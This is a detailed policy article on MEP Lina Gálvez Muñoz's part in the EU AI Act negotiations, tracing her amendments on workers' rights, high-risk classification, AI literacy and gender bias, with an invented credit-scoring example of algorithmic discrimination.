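# Lina Gálvez Muñoz and the EU AI Act negotiations, 2021–2024

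## The AI Act and Gálvez's role in Parliament

Lina Gálvez Muñoz is a Spanish economic historian who has sat in the European Parliament since 2019 with its centre-left group, the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D). During her first term, Parliament negotiated the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and Parliament approved it in March 2024. Gálvez did not lead the work on it, but she belonged to committees with an interest in its subject, signed some amendments and voted on at least part of the work. What she asked for has to be pieced together from these memberships, amendments and votes.

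Gálvez had a long academic record before she worked on the AI Act. The curriculum vitae on her website, linagalvez.eu's *Lina Gálvez Muñoz*, lists a doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence and posts in Reading and Madrid before the Universidad Pablo de Olavide in Seville, where she is a professor of economic history. Much of her published work is in feminist economics, which studies unpaid care alongside paid work and how economic change affects women and men. She edited a book on the care economy in 2016, and in 2018 she wrote a report chapter on robotisation and employment, with "unequal impacts" in its subtitle. She then spent a year, 2018 to 2019, as minister for knowledge, research and universities in the regional government of Andalusia before entering Parliament.

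### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. Face-recognition software may be subject to few obligations when it unlocks a phone but strict ones when a public authority uses it to identify people.

The Act prohibits some practices entirely or almost entirely, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits, with unjustified consequences), manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as kidnappings and terrorist threats.

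The next category is high-risk systems, which the Act allows only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some are safety parts of products such as medical devices. Others fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas. The areas on that list that matter most for Gálvez are employment and access to essential services such as social benefits. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, is a provider. Before it sells the software, it must examine the data it trained the system on, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. An employer who buys the software is a deployer and has fewer duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell workers about the system. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, must also carry out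 a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights, before they first use it. A system in an Annex III area can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task.

Below that, the Act mostly requires transparency. Chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The Act places no requirements on most other AI in everyday use.

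General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit badly into a scheme that regulates AI by use, because one model can have thousands of uses. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and included no chapter on such models. Parliament added rules for them in 2023. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote that May, members wanted developers to assess and reduce the models' risks, and wanted summaries of the copyrighted training data for generative models. The final law keeps a version of these rules, with lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable.

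The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed its obligations for high-risk systems, which are the ones closest to Gálvez's concerns.

### Who negotiated it, and when

EU laws of this type need the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each first settles its own position. The two then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present.

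In Parliament, one or two members called rapporteurs draft the text, and each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with them. Parliament gave the AI Act jointly to its internal market and civil liberties committees. In December 2021 they appointed as rapporteurs Brando Benifei, an Italian in Gálvez's own group, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. Parliament also asked its industry, culture, legal affairs, environment and transport committees for opinions, which are formal advice to the lead committees (European Parliament, 2023). It did not ask the employment or women's rights committees, and Gálvez sat on both.

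The first three of the five were "associated" committees, a status that gave them a stronger position than the others and can bring sole responsibility for particular articles. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted the industry committee's opinion. The report lists Axel Voss, a German from the EPP, as rapporteur for the legal affairs committee. However, the website of Estrella Durá, another Spanish Socialist member (estrelladura.eu), describes her fellow Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco as that committee's negotiator in the final talks, with sole responsibility for the articles on transparency, human oversight and codes of conduct. The two accounts need not conflict, since the first concerns the committee's opinion and the second the later negotiation.

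The joint committees voted on 11 May 2023. The roll call in Parliament's report lists 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining, while that day's press release gave 84 in favour. Gálvez belonged to neither committee and did not take part. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogues began at once. The European Parliament (2023) recorded meetings in June, July, September and October in its legislative tracker. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 8 December, after a final round that lasted 36 hours according to Durá's page.

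Spain took over the rotating presidency of the Council from Sweden on 1 July 2023 and held it until the end of the year, so a government led by Gálvez's party represented the member states for most of the negotiation. This is not evidence that she had a role in the talks. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024.

### What her posts let her do

Gálvez's most important post for the Act in the 2019–2024 term was as a vice-chair of the industry committee. A vice-chair helps to run the committee and stands in for its chair, but has no special say over the content of an opinion. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that the S&D shadow rapporteur for the Act on that committee was Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finn. (Parltrack is an independent database built from Parliament's published documents.) Gálvez could table amendments and vote.

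The European Parliament (2022) lists Gálvez among the 61 members who voted for the industry committee's opinion on the AI Act, adopted on 14 June 2022. Two members of The Left voted against. Among other things, the opinion called for an EU-wide programme of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a public authority's supervision before releasing it. Small companies in the programme were to get help with compliance costs, including support for studying how their systems affect fundamental rights. Gálvez's vote is weak evidence of her own priorities, because conservatives, liberals, Greens and two members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group voted for the same text.

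Gálvez was a substitute on the employment committee, which meant she could speak and take on files but could vote only in place of an absent full member. The committee had no opinion to write on the Act, so it offered her no formal way to shape it. In 2020, however, she had drafted the committee's opinion on the ethics of artificial intelligence as its rapporteur. That opinion was part of the preparation for a resolution that García del Blanco steered through Parliament that October. The Commission's proposal for the Act cites the resolution in its opening recitals, although the citation alone cannot show whether any of her requests reached the proposal.

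The women's rights committee, where Gálvez was a full member and which she has chaired since 2024, gave no opinion on the AI Act either. Through the committee, she could raise gender equality in other reports.

Gálvez also sat on the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of members who commission research for Parliament. The panel decides on all of its activities and only its members vote, as STOA's *History and mission* explains, and in February 2020 it made artificial intelligence its top priority. One result was research directly relevant to her subject. *STOA study on the use of artificial intelligence in workplace management* (Boucher, 2022) summarised the research, which found that AI could make work more precarious, widen employers' powers of surveillance and in some cases hamper trade unions, and which set out options for changing the AI Act and other laws.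 The researchers presented it to the panel in May 2022, while the committees were still working on the Act. Parliament's European Science-Media Hub later wrote, in *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament’s legislative term* (2024), that the panel had been "feeding the discussions" ahead of the Act. That may well be true of the panel, but Boucher does not mention Gálvez, and her seat on the panel does not show that she shared the study's views. After the Act passed, she opened a workshop on generative AI in science in April 2025, by then as the panel's vice-chair (García Higuera, 2025).

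Gálvez had larger responsibilities on other files that term. As rapporteur, she led the drafting of Parliament's position on the Cyber Solidarity Act, which covers joint responses to cyberattacks, and of a report on women's poverty in Europe.

### What can count as her position

Parliament held its main debate on the Act on 13 June 2023, the day before it adopted its position. The verbatim record, also listed under the Irish heading *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (European Parliament, 2023), contains no speech by Gálvez, and she was not among the ten members who added written statements.

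Gálvez took no part in the debate, but other members raised her subjects. Kateřina Konečná of The Left complained that the text would not automatically treat AI in hiring and dismissal as high-risk. Samira Rafaela, a Dutch liberal, warned that AI can exclude and discriminate against people where their social and economic rights are at stake. The Finnish conservative Sirpa Pietikäinen wrote that systems built mostly by white Western men may push women to the margins. The political groups ration speaking time in plenary, which is short. Petar Vitanov spoke for S&D, and García del Blanco and Kumpula-Natri were among the group's other speakers. Written statements use no speaking time, and Carlos Zorrinho, who sat with Gálvez on the industry committee for the same group, filed one. Her absence does not indicate indifference or dissent, but it leaves no statement from her in the largest public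 discussion of the Act before the trilogues.

The amendments are more promising, though there are few of them. Parltrack lists more than 5,000 amendments under Gálvez's name that term, 30 of them to the Act. The figure for the Act is 113 for Kumpula-Natri and, according to Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, 385 for René Repasi, a German Socialist on one of the lead committees. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, said in the June debate that Parliament had worked through 3,300 amendments in all. The counts for individual members measure signatures more than effort, because an amendment with eight signatories appears under all eight names.

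An amendment is the best available evidence of what a member wanted from a law, because it records the exact words she proposed to add or delete, with her name and a date. It does not show who wrote those words, since members often sign text that a colleague or the political group's staff drafted. It also does not show that she influenced the final law. The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs combine hundreds of amendments into compromises, and if one of her phrases appears in the final law, several other people may have asked for the same thing.

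The rapporteur drafts a committee opinion, but other members amend it and vote on it, so the adopted version expresses the committee's position and can include points the rapporteur disliked, even though it carries her name. Plenary speeches are in the member's own words, but a minute leaves room for a general commitment and rarely for a legal demand. Votes are the easiest to verify but the hardest to interpret, because a member votes yes or no on hundreds of provisions at once. Only a separate vote on a single amendment comes close to showing a member's view on a single point.

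Statements by Gálvez's group are not evidence of her own position unless she signed them or spoke in them. This includes press releases from the Spanish Socialist delegation, which commented extensively on the Act while she was its deputy secretary-general. Those releases give positions that the delegation's members were willing to accept, not necessarily the views each of them held.

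## Fundamental rights and high-risk uses at work and in social services

Gálvez wrote about AI at work before the AI Act existed, in the employment committee's 2020 opinion on the ethics of AI. The opinion, one of the five committee texts in Parltrack's *5 Opinions of Lina GÁLVEZ MUÑOZ*, went to the legal affairs committee, which was preparing to ask the Commission for a law. Her amendments to the Act two years later are more precise, but fewer of them concern work than her committee posts might suggest.

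### The 2020 opinion

Other members tabled amendments to Gálvez's draft in June 2020, and Parltrack's *Activities of Ádám KÓSA related to 2020/2012(INL)* dates the finished opinion to 7 September. The amendments are evidence of what she first wrote, because each reproduces the passage it would change. Parltrack runs the old and new words together, but words that appear in different members' versions of the same paragraph almost certainly come from the draft.

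By that test, the main sentence of paragraph 2 is hers, since it appears in both of Parltrack's pages *Activities of Petra DE SUTTER related to 2020/2012(INL)* and *9 Amendments of Margarita DE LA PISA CARRIÓN related to 2020/2012(INL)*. Gálvez wrote that AI could improve working conditions and the quality of life, but could also lead to "disproportionate and illegal surveillance of workers", discrimination by biased algorithms and a loss of dignity and autonomy. Paragraph 3 seems to have called for mandatory information for users and consumers about the ethical aspects of AI applications, but the evidence is weaker because it comes only from de la Pisa Carrión's amendment.

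Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Sylvie BRUNET related to 2020/2012(INL)* includes a passage more directly relevant to the later Act, a call to consult workers and their representatives, and give them sufficient information, before AI applications come into use. Consultation is a stronger right than information because the employer has to hear the workers' views as well as tell them its plans. It is unclear whether Gálvez or Brunet, a French liberal, wrote the passage, so it is weaker evidence of Gálvez's position than paragraph 2.

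None of these passages mentions dismissal, training or human review of automated decisions, and only the reference to biased algorithms is obviously relevant to hiring. They mostly describe risks and would have needed a lot of work to become legal rules.

The opinion also had limited formal weight. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) annexes it, but lists four other committees, and not the employment committee, as associated committees. In the report, the legal affairs committee wrote that the EU's rules on AI should ensure respect for workers' rights, and noted concerns that existing employment law might no longer be adequate. Gálvez's committee may have contributed to those lines, but six other committees also gave advice.

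Gálvez's amendments to the Act reuse vocabulary from the legal affairs committee's 2020 report. The committee had wanted common ethical principles written into law, with duties for "developers, deployers and users" of AI. The Commission instead modelled its 2021 proposal on product-safety law, in which most duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. Many of the amendments Gálvez signed in 2022 would have moved the text back towards the 2020 approach. Ibán García del Blanco, who had led the work on the 2020 report, co-signed all the amendments discussed below, so some of the wording may well be his.

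### The amendments of 2022

Gálvez tabled her 30 amendments in the industry committee. The committee's first amendment file, the European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022), is dated 31 March 2022 and contains 27 of them. It ends at Article 8, so the other three may concern later articles or the annexes.

Her name comes first on all 27, which suggests that she initiated or at least coordinated them. Her co-signatories were all from S&D. García del Blanco, Carlos Zorrinho, Robert Hajšel, Romana Jerković and Adriana Maldonado López signed all of them, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri signed all but one, and Josianne Cutajar signed about half.

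Twenty-one of the 27 amendments change recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot impose a duty on its own. Most of Gálvez Muñoz's amendments would therefore have had limited legal effect even if Parliament and the Council had accepted them in full.

The most common subject is ethics. Some of these changes are more substantial than others. One of the slight ones would have allowed emergency exceptions to the usual checks only for "ethically justified" reasons, without a test for what counts as justified. The remaining amendments mainly concern the environment, public understanding of AI, clear information for users, the division of duties between companies, and gender equality. The table tracks five demands that apply to AI in general.

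| Subject | Commission proposal, 2021 | Gálvez and co-signatories, 2022 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | A set of principles for all AI systems, with mandatory codes of conduct | A recital lists principles; the codes remain voluntary |
| Manipulation | Ban on hidden techniques used in order to distort behaviour | Removal of most references to intention from the recital | Ban covers techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour |
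| Definition of a serious incident | Death, or serious damage to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | Also serious damage to fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law | Also breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| AI literacy | No provision | A definition, and promotion in all sectors of society | A definition, and a duty on providers and deployers to see that their staff have sufficient AI literacy |
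| General-purpose systems | No specific rules | Anyone who adapts one to a specific purpose has a developer's duties | Anyone who turns one to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider |

Of Gálvez Muñoz's proposals, her amendment on AI literacy most closely matches the Act. It defined AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people make an "informed deployment" of AI and become aware of its opportunities and risks. The Act's definition uses the same phrases in the same order but leaves out her hope that literacy would promote democratic control of AI. The Act's literacy duty concerns staff, whereas she had wanted to reach citizens of all ages. The similar wording does not show that the negotiators took it from her.

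Gálvez wanted the definition of a serious incident to include damage to fundamental rights, and the final definition does cover such rights. But its wording almost exactly matches two other amendments in the same file, one by Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, and one by Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of The Left. The Commission had already required providers to report malfunctions that breached laws protecting fundamental rights. So this part of her demand was met, but the law changed less than the new definition suggests.

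### What workers must be told

Her most important amendment on work concerned recital 36. In the Commission's version, AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring was to count as high-risk because it could affect people's careers and livelihoods. Gálvez kept that classification, added effects on health and safety at work to the reasons for it, and called for specific requirements on transparency, information and human oversight. She also wanted trade unions and workers' representatives to be informed about any AI system used at work and to have access to "any documentation created under this Regulation".

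Access to the documents was the most far-reaching part. Providers write their technical documentation mainly for the authorities, and employers get only the much shorter instructions for use. Read literally, the amendment would have given a union more information than the employer had. A good argument for some access is that a union can hardly challenge a system that rates warehouse workers if it does not know what the system measures. But the documents can also contain trade secrets, and the amendment included no rule on confidentiality. The amendment was also only a recital, and none of the 27 amendments created a matching right in an article.

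Parliament's June 2023 position required employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system at work, and to inform the employees affected. It did not give unions the technical documents. The final Article 26(7) requires employers to inform both the representatives and the affected workers, but does not require consultation. Other EU and national laws may still require consultation, and a recital confirms that the Act leaves those duties in place.

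Gálvez got part of what she asked for in her amendment. A binding article gives workers' representatives a right to information, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not entitle them to the documents. The amendment did not ask for consultation, so it does not show that she lost the argument over consultation. Employers do not yet have to comply, because the 2026 omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations.

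Kountoura took the strictest position in the committee, proposing amendments to prohibit AI for recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, while Gálvez accepted that employers could use such systems under conditions.

The AI Act is an internal market law, and one of its purposes is to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it expressly lets them. Gálvez's amendment to recital 14 would have let them adopt further national measures on transparency and human oversight. The final Article 2(11), which Parliament had included in its 2023 position, allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers whose employers use AI. It allows more kinds of protection than her amendment, which was not limited to workers.

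Since 2021, Spanish law has given works councils the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, including hiring and continued employment. That is fairly close to the access Gálvez wanted, and Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets Spain keep this law.

The ban on emotion recognition at work, in Article 5(1)(f), is a stronger protection than anything in her amendment on employment. The Commission had not proposed it. Parliament's 2023 position banned the technology in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, but the final law kept the ban only for workplaces and schools. The ban appears in none of the 27 amendments, although the file contains all the committee's amendments to Article 5, so it cannot be credited to her.

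### Benefits and impact assessments

Gálvez's amendments contain very little on social services. The Commission had already listed systems that decide on eligibility for public benefits as high-risk in point 5 of Annex III. The reason, given in Recital 37, was that people who apply for benefits usually depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority. Kountoura wanted to prohibit such systems, but Gálvez did not amend the recital. Parliament widened point 5 in 2023, and the final list includes eligibility for essential benefits and services such as healthcare, as well as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

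Another of her amendments, to recital 48 on human oversight, would have mattered to people on benefits, though it does not mention them. The Commission wanted high-risk systems, "where appropriate", to have built-in limits that they could not override and to respond to a human operator. Gálvez wanted this to apply at least wherever a fully automated decision had legal or otherwise significant effects. An example would be a system that stops someone's housing benefit without an official looking at the case. The final recital keeps "where appropriate" and leaves out her minimum. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can disregard its output or stop it, but the Commission's proposal already contained this.

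Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment. Its 2023 position required almost every deployer of a high-risk system to carry one out, and larger deployers to seek the views of groups likely to be affected, including trade unions and employers' organisations. Article 27 of the final law is much narrower. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority of the results, but have no firm duty to consult anyone.

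A municipal office that uses AI to check benefit claims must carry out an impact assessment, as must a public hospital that uses AI to choose between nurses. A private supermarket chain can use the same hiring software without one, though a rejected applicant has no less at stake there. The narrower rule is defensible on practical grounds, because a broader one might require hundreds of thousands of small employers to write assessments of similar software, and they would probably copy the seller's. Gálvez did not request an impact assessment in any of her 27 amendments, so there is no basis for crediting her with the article or treating its narrowing as her defeat.

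### When a hiring tool is high-risk

Most of these protections apply only if a system counts as high-risk, and the rule for deciding this changed twice. The rule applies, for example, to a tool that scores 400 applications for a job and sends the top 20 to a recruiter.

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI tools for "screening or filtering applications" from job candidates as high-risk because Annex III listed that use, without requiring an assessment of how much harm each tool could do.

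Under Parliament's 2023 position, hiring stayed on the list, but a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who thought its tool posed no such risk had to notify the national authority and give reasons, and the authority had three months to object. The provider of the scoring tool could have made that argument, but the tool would very probably still have been high-risk, because 380 people could lose their chance of a job without a human reading their applications.

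Kateřina Konečná correctly objected in the June 2023 debate that, under Parliament's text, AI used in hiring and dismissal would not always be high-risk. The Commission had treated these uses as high-risk automatically. Parliament usually asked for stricter rules than the Commission, but it made this one weaker.

Article 6(3) of the final law also exempts some listed systems from the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepare for an assessment. The seller of the scoring tool could not rely on the last of these, even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data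 to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work, and it clearly includes scoring applicants on their CVs.

If the tool only converted CVs into a common format, it could be exempt. A tool that rejects every application without a particular driving licence is a harder case, but it is better read as high-risk. Its provider could call this a narrow procedural task and deny that checking one fact amounts to profiling. But Article 6(3) exempts only systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and this tool would determine which applicants stay in the competition. If it misread a foreign licence, the applicant might never find out why they were rejected.

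The final text therefore resolves most of Konečná's objection. Software that ranks applicants, or recommends employees for dismissal based on their performance, evaluates people and cannot use the exemption. Her remaining objection is mainly about enforcement. Under the 2024 text, the provider decides whether its own system is exempt, records its reasons and registers the system. It no longer has to notify an authority in advance and give it three months to object. Authorities can correct a wrong classification and fine a provider that used one to avoid the rules, but only if they discover it.

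There is still a reasonable case for a filter. Annex III describes broad purposes, and without an exemption a program that sorts CVs by date could need the same documentation and testing as one that predicts which applicants will do well. That would cost small companies money without protecting anyone, and would give authorities more files to check. In 2022, a group of centre-right members, including Eva Maydell, proposed a filter in the industry committee under which a system would be high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use posed significant risks. Virkkunen went further on task allocation, writing that this was what AI did best and that it "does not raise fundamental rights issues".

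That is plausible for a rota based on when people are available, but much less so for software that gives the slowest workers the worst shifts. The final Annex III makes roughly this distinction, listing task allocation only when it depends on people's behaviour or personal traits. An exemption of this kind, combined with the rule on profiling, seems better than either extreme, provided that authorities check providers' claims.

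Gálvez's view of the filter is unknown, and her amendments don't show whether she would have supported it. Her amendment to recital 36 kept hiring and dismissal in the high-risk category without exceptions, but in March 2022 the Commission's text contained no exemption for her to oppose. Her amendment to recital 27 kept a sentence limiting the high-risk category to systems with a "significant harmful impact", an idea that supporters of a filter later relied on.

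## Gender equality and biased AI systems

Gálvez entered Parliament as a feminist economist and sat on its women's rights committee, but gender takes up little space in her amendments to the AI Act. At least two of the amendments she tabled in March 2022 mention it. One added "gender equality" to recital 15, which lists the values and rights that manipulative and exploitative uses of AI violate. Another, on AI literacy, covers citizens of all ages, "including women and girls", in the European Parliament's file. Her amendment on AI at work also kept the Commission's warning that hiring systems may perpetuate discrimination against women.

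Gálvez may also have signed three other amendments. Parltrack lists them under Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, who co-signed almost all of Gálvez's amendments, but does not list the other signatories. One included gender equality among the rights to consider when classifying a system as high-risk. Another included a warning that badly designed systems in education may violate this right. The third, on training data, proposed "specific attention to women, vulnerable groups and children".

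All of these amendments were to recitals, and little of their wording survived. Final recital 28, which replaced recital 15, does not mention gender equality, and the Act's provisions on literacy do not mention women and girls. Parliament's 2023 position would have required the EU and member states to promote literacy with "proper gender and age balance", but this is not in the final law. Final recital 48 does include gender equality among the rights relevant to high-risk classification, as the first of the three amendments on Kumpula-Natri's list had proposed.

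### Her articles and speeches

Gálvez's articles from the negotiation years deal with women's rights and technology more generally. In "Nuestros datos, nuestros cuerpos" ("Our data, our bodies"), dated 15 June 2023 on her website, Gálvez (2023) warned about companies collecting data on women seeking reproductive health services, which she considered dangerous in countries where those services are under attack. Parliament had adopted its position on the Act the day before, but she introduced the article as being about surveillance, without mentioning the Act. Two weeks later she wrote about the progress of a proposed directive on violence against women. The magazine Social Europe lists three articles by her, and none has AI in its title or summary.

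In 2021, Parliament adopted two resolutions closer to the subject, one on the digital gender gap and one on women in science and technology. Their rapporteurs were Maria da Graça Carvalho and Susana Solís Pérez, so the texts are not evidence of what Gálvez proposed.

She was more explicit about AI after the Act passed. In a human rights debate on 20 January 2026, she spoke as chair of the women's rights committee and called for democratic oversight of AI and an assessment of its impact on human rights, especially those of women and girls. The German political party Partei des Fortschritts publishes a translation of the speech. Her 2022 amendment on literacy had already combined democratic control of AI with attention to women and girls, so she seems to have kept this part of her view. The call for impact assessments looks newer, since none of her 27 amendments in the first file asked for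 one.

### How a credit score can disadvantage women

Gálvez's 2020 opinion named discrimination by biased algorithms as a risk but did not explain how it arises. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos discriminatorios* (Lousada Arochena, 2024) describes a well-known case, Amazon's recruitment software. Amazon trained the software on ten years of CVs. Most applicants for technical jobs in that period were men, so the system favoured men and screened out qualified women. The company tried to correct this, failed, and abandoned the system.

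Bias can also arise because there is less data about women. Rodríguez Fernández (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, género y trabajo*, cites an estimate that 69% of men and 63% of women worldwide use the internet, a difference of 259 million people. She adds that researchers have often taken men as the standard when collecting data, and many statistics do not separate the sexes. A system with fewer examples of women is likely to make more mistakes about them.

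Deleting sex from the data does not solve the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. A bank removes sex from the records of 2,000 past loan applications, half from men and half from women, and trains a credit-scoring system on them. All the applicants were equally likely to repay, but the bank's loan officers approved 80% of the men and only 50% of the women. The records still show career breaks, which 100 of the men and 500 of the women had taken. The officers ignored these breaks when they made their decisions.

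| Applicants (invented numbers) | Men approved | Women approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 80 of 100 | 250 of 500 | 330 of 600 (55%) |
| Without a career break | 720 of 900 | 250 of 500 | 970 of 1,400 (69%) |

The system learns to imitate the officers. It gives people with a career break a score of 55 and everyone else a score of 69, the percentages of each group that the officers approved. A career break does not predict whether someone will repay. It lowers the score only because most people with a break are women, and the officers turned down women more often.

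If the bank now lends to everyone who scores above 60, and new applicants resemble the old ones, it will accept 90% of the men and 50% of the women, widening the gap from 30 percentage points to 40. The gap may also persist, because the bank never finds out that the people it rejected would have repaid, and its next set of training data will contain even more refusals of people with career breaks. Lousada Arochena compares human bias to addition and automated bias to multiplication.

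The bank had as many records of women as of men, so collecting more data on women would not have helped. It would have done better to train the system on who repaid their loans instead of who got one. The bank also needs to know the sex of at least some applicants when it tests the system, or it cannot detect the gap between women and men.

Real lending is harder than this, because some of the differences may be relevant. If people who have taken career breaks earn less, and lower earners default more often, an accurate system will still give women lower scores on average. The lender could reasonably reply that it did not cause the pay gap and should not lend to people who may be unable to repay. A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services leaves room for this defence. It prohibits a neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage unless the criterion is an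 appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The bank in the example could not justify using career breaks, but a lender whose criterion did predict repayment would have a much better case.

### Developers, jobs and online violence

Another common argument is that AI systems are biased because mostly men build them. Parliament took this view in a resolution of May 2022. *Inteligencia artificial e igualdad de mujeres y hombres* (Senent Vidal and Ventura Franch, 2024) quotes the resolution as saying that a lack of diversity among developers reinforces bias. None of the amendments that Gálvez shared with Kumpula-Natri asked for more women on development teams. In a March 2025 speech about education and skills, not the AI Act, Gálvez welcomed plans to train more girls and women in science and technology, and said she wanted more men in jobs that mostly women do.

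More women on the team might not have helped the bank's applicants. A mixed team that trained a system to copy the loan officers would have produced the same scores unless someone had questioned the decision to copy them, which an outside auditor could also have done. There are good reasons to want more women in well-paid technical jobs, but systems built by diverse teams still need to be tested.

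As an academic, Gálvez had studied the unequal effects of automation on jobs in her 2018 chapter on robotisation. In the industry committee, however, Gianna Gancia and Matteo Adinolfi, of Italy's far-right League, proposed a recital on the subject. They wrote that automation would affect women more because more women do routine work, and they wanted more women in decision-making and in scientific and technical studies. Eva Kaili and Ivo Hristov, two members of Gálvez's group, suggested a separate fund to help labour markets adjust to AI, but Gálvez signed neither their amendment nor the one from Gancia and Adinolfi.

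Women will not necessarily lose more jobs than men to AI. They hold many of the clerical jobs that AI can automate, but also many care jobs that are harder to automate, and AI can do much of the work in male-dominated occupations such as programming. Even if they do lose more, the AI Act is a poor tool for dealing with job losses. A payroll program can be accurate, unbiased and well documented and still replace a payroll clerk, who then needs retraining or income support.

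Online violence is a more direct harm. EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency, reports that six in ten women politicians experience it, and warns of footage altered to be sexually explicit. On 12 December 2024, nine months after Parliament approved the Act, Gálvez opened a hearing on women's safety online, according to Agence Europe's *Protecting women against digital violence, imperative for European Union*. The amendments she shared with Kumpula-Natri do not mention violence against women.

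The Act's disclosure rule for deepfakes is useful against political disinformation, but a fake sexual image humiliates its victim even when labelled. The directive on violence against women, also adopted in 2024, requires member states to make it a crime to publish these images without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. Criminal law is the more obvious remedy, but the police first have to find the culprit. Regulating the software can prevent some of the images, and the EU banned "nudifier" systems in 2026.

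### Binding rules and voluntary codes

Article 10 is the Act's main rule on biased data, and it is binding. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The article emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when a bank's repeated refusals shape the data its system later uses.

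The Commission's version required only an examination "in view of possible biases". An amendment on Kumpula-Natri's list added fundamental rights and discriminatory results. Three of Gálvez's 30 amendments are not in the committee's first amendment file. This amendment is in the second file, so it could be one of the three, but Parltrack's list does not show whether she signed it.

Credit scoring is in Annex III, so Article 10 covers the bank's system. The provider would have to look for the link between career breaks and sex and address it. How much it must do is less clear, because the article sets no maximum gap between men and women and no method for measuring fairness. A provider who reduced the gap from 40 points to 25 might argue that this was enough. Article 10 also lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. Sex is not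 in that legal category, so providers can test for gender bias under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 10 does not mention women or gender, but several of the non-binding recitals do. Recital 57 repeats the Commission's warning about discrimination against women in hiring, promotion and dismissal. Recital 58 adds gender, which the Commission's version had left out, to the grounds on which credit scoring may discriminate. Gálvez had not amended that recital. Recital 27 includes gender equality in a set of non-binding ethical principles for AI.

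Article 95 is the provision that most directly addresses the debate about developers. It covers codes of conduct that companies can apply to any AI system, and says that these may include diverse development teams and the prevention of harm to gender equality. The EU's AI Office and the member states must help to draw up such codes, but companies do not have to follow them. Gálvez's demand for mandatory codes failed, and Article 95 is where that failure matters most for gender equality. Still, it is hard to see what a mandatory code would have required from the maker of a spam filter, and a vague duty for every system could have taken up time that authorities need for AI used in hiring and credit.

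Rodríguez Fernández argues that society should use law, not ethics, to decide which decisions AI may make. By that standard, Article 10 matters far more than the recitals and codes. Senent Vidal and Ventura Franch wanted the law to be more explicit about gender bias. They criticised the 2021 proposal because none of its articles mentioned it, and called Parliament's 2023 amendments another missed opportunity. They wanted checks for gender bias at every stage of a system's development and use, accredited equality training for the people who work on it, and a balance of women and men in the bodies that make decisions about it.

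The final law partly meets the first of these demands. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data and monitor the systems after sale, but the Act does not specifically require them to look for gender bias. It requires AI literacy but no training in equality. Its only firm rule on balanced representation requires the Commission to ensure fair gender representation on a panel of scientific experts that supports enforcement. This rule does not cover companies' developers or managers.

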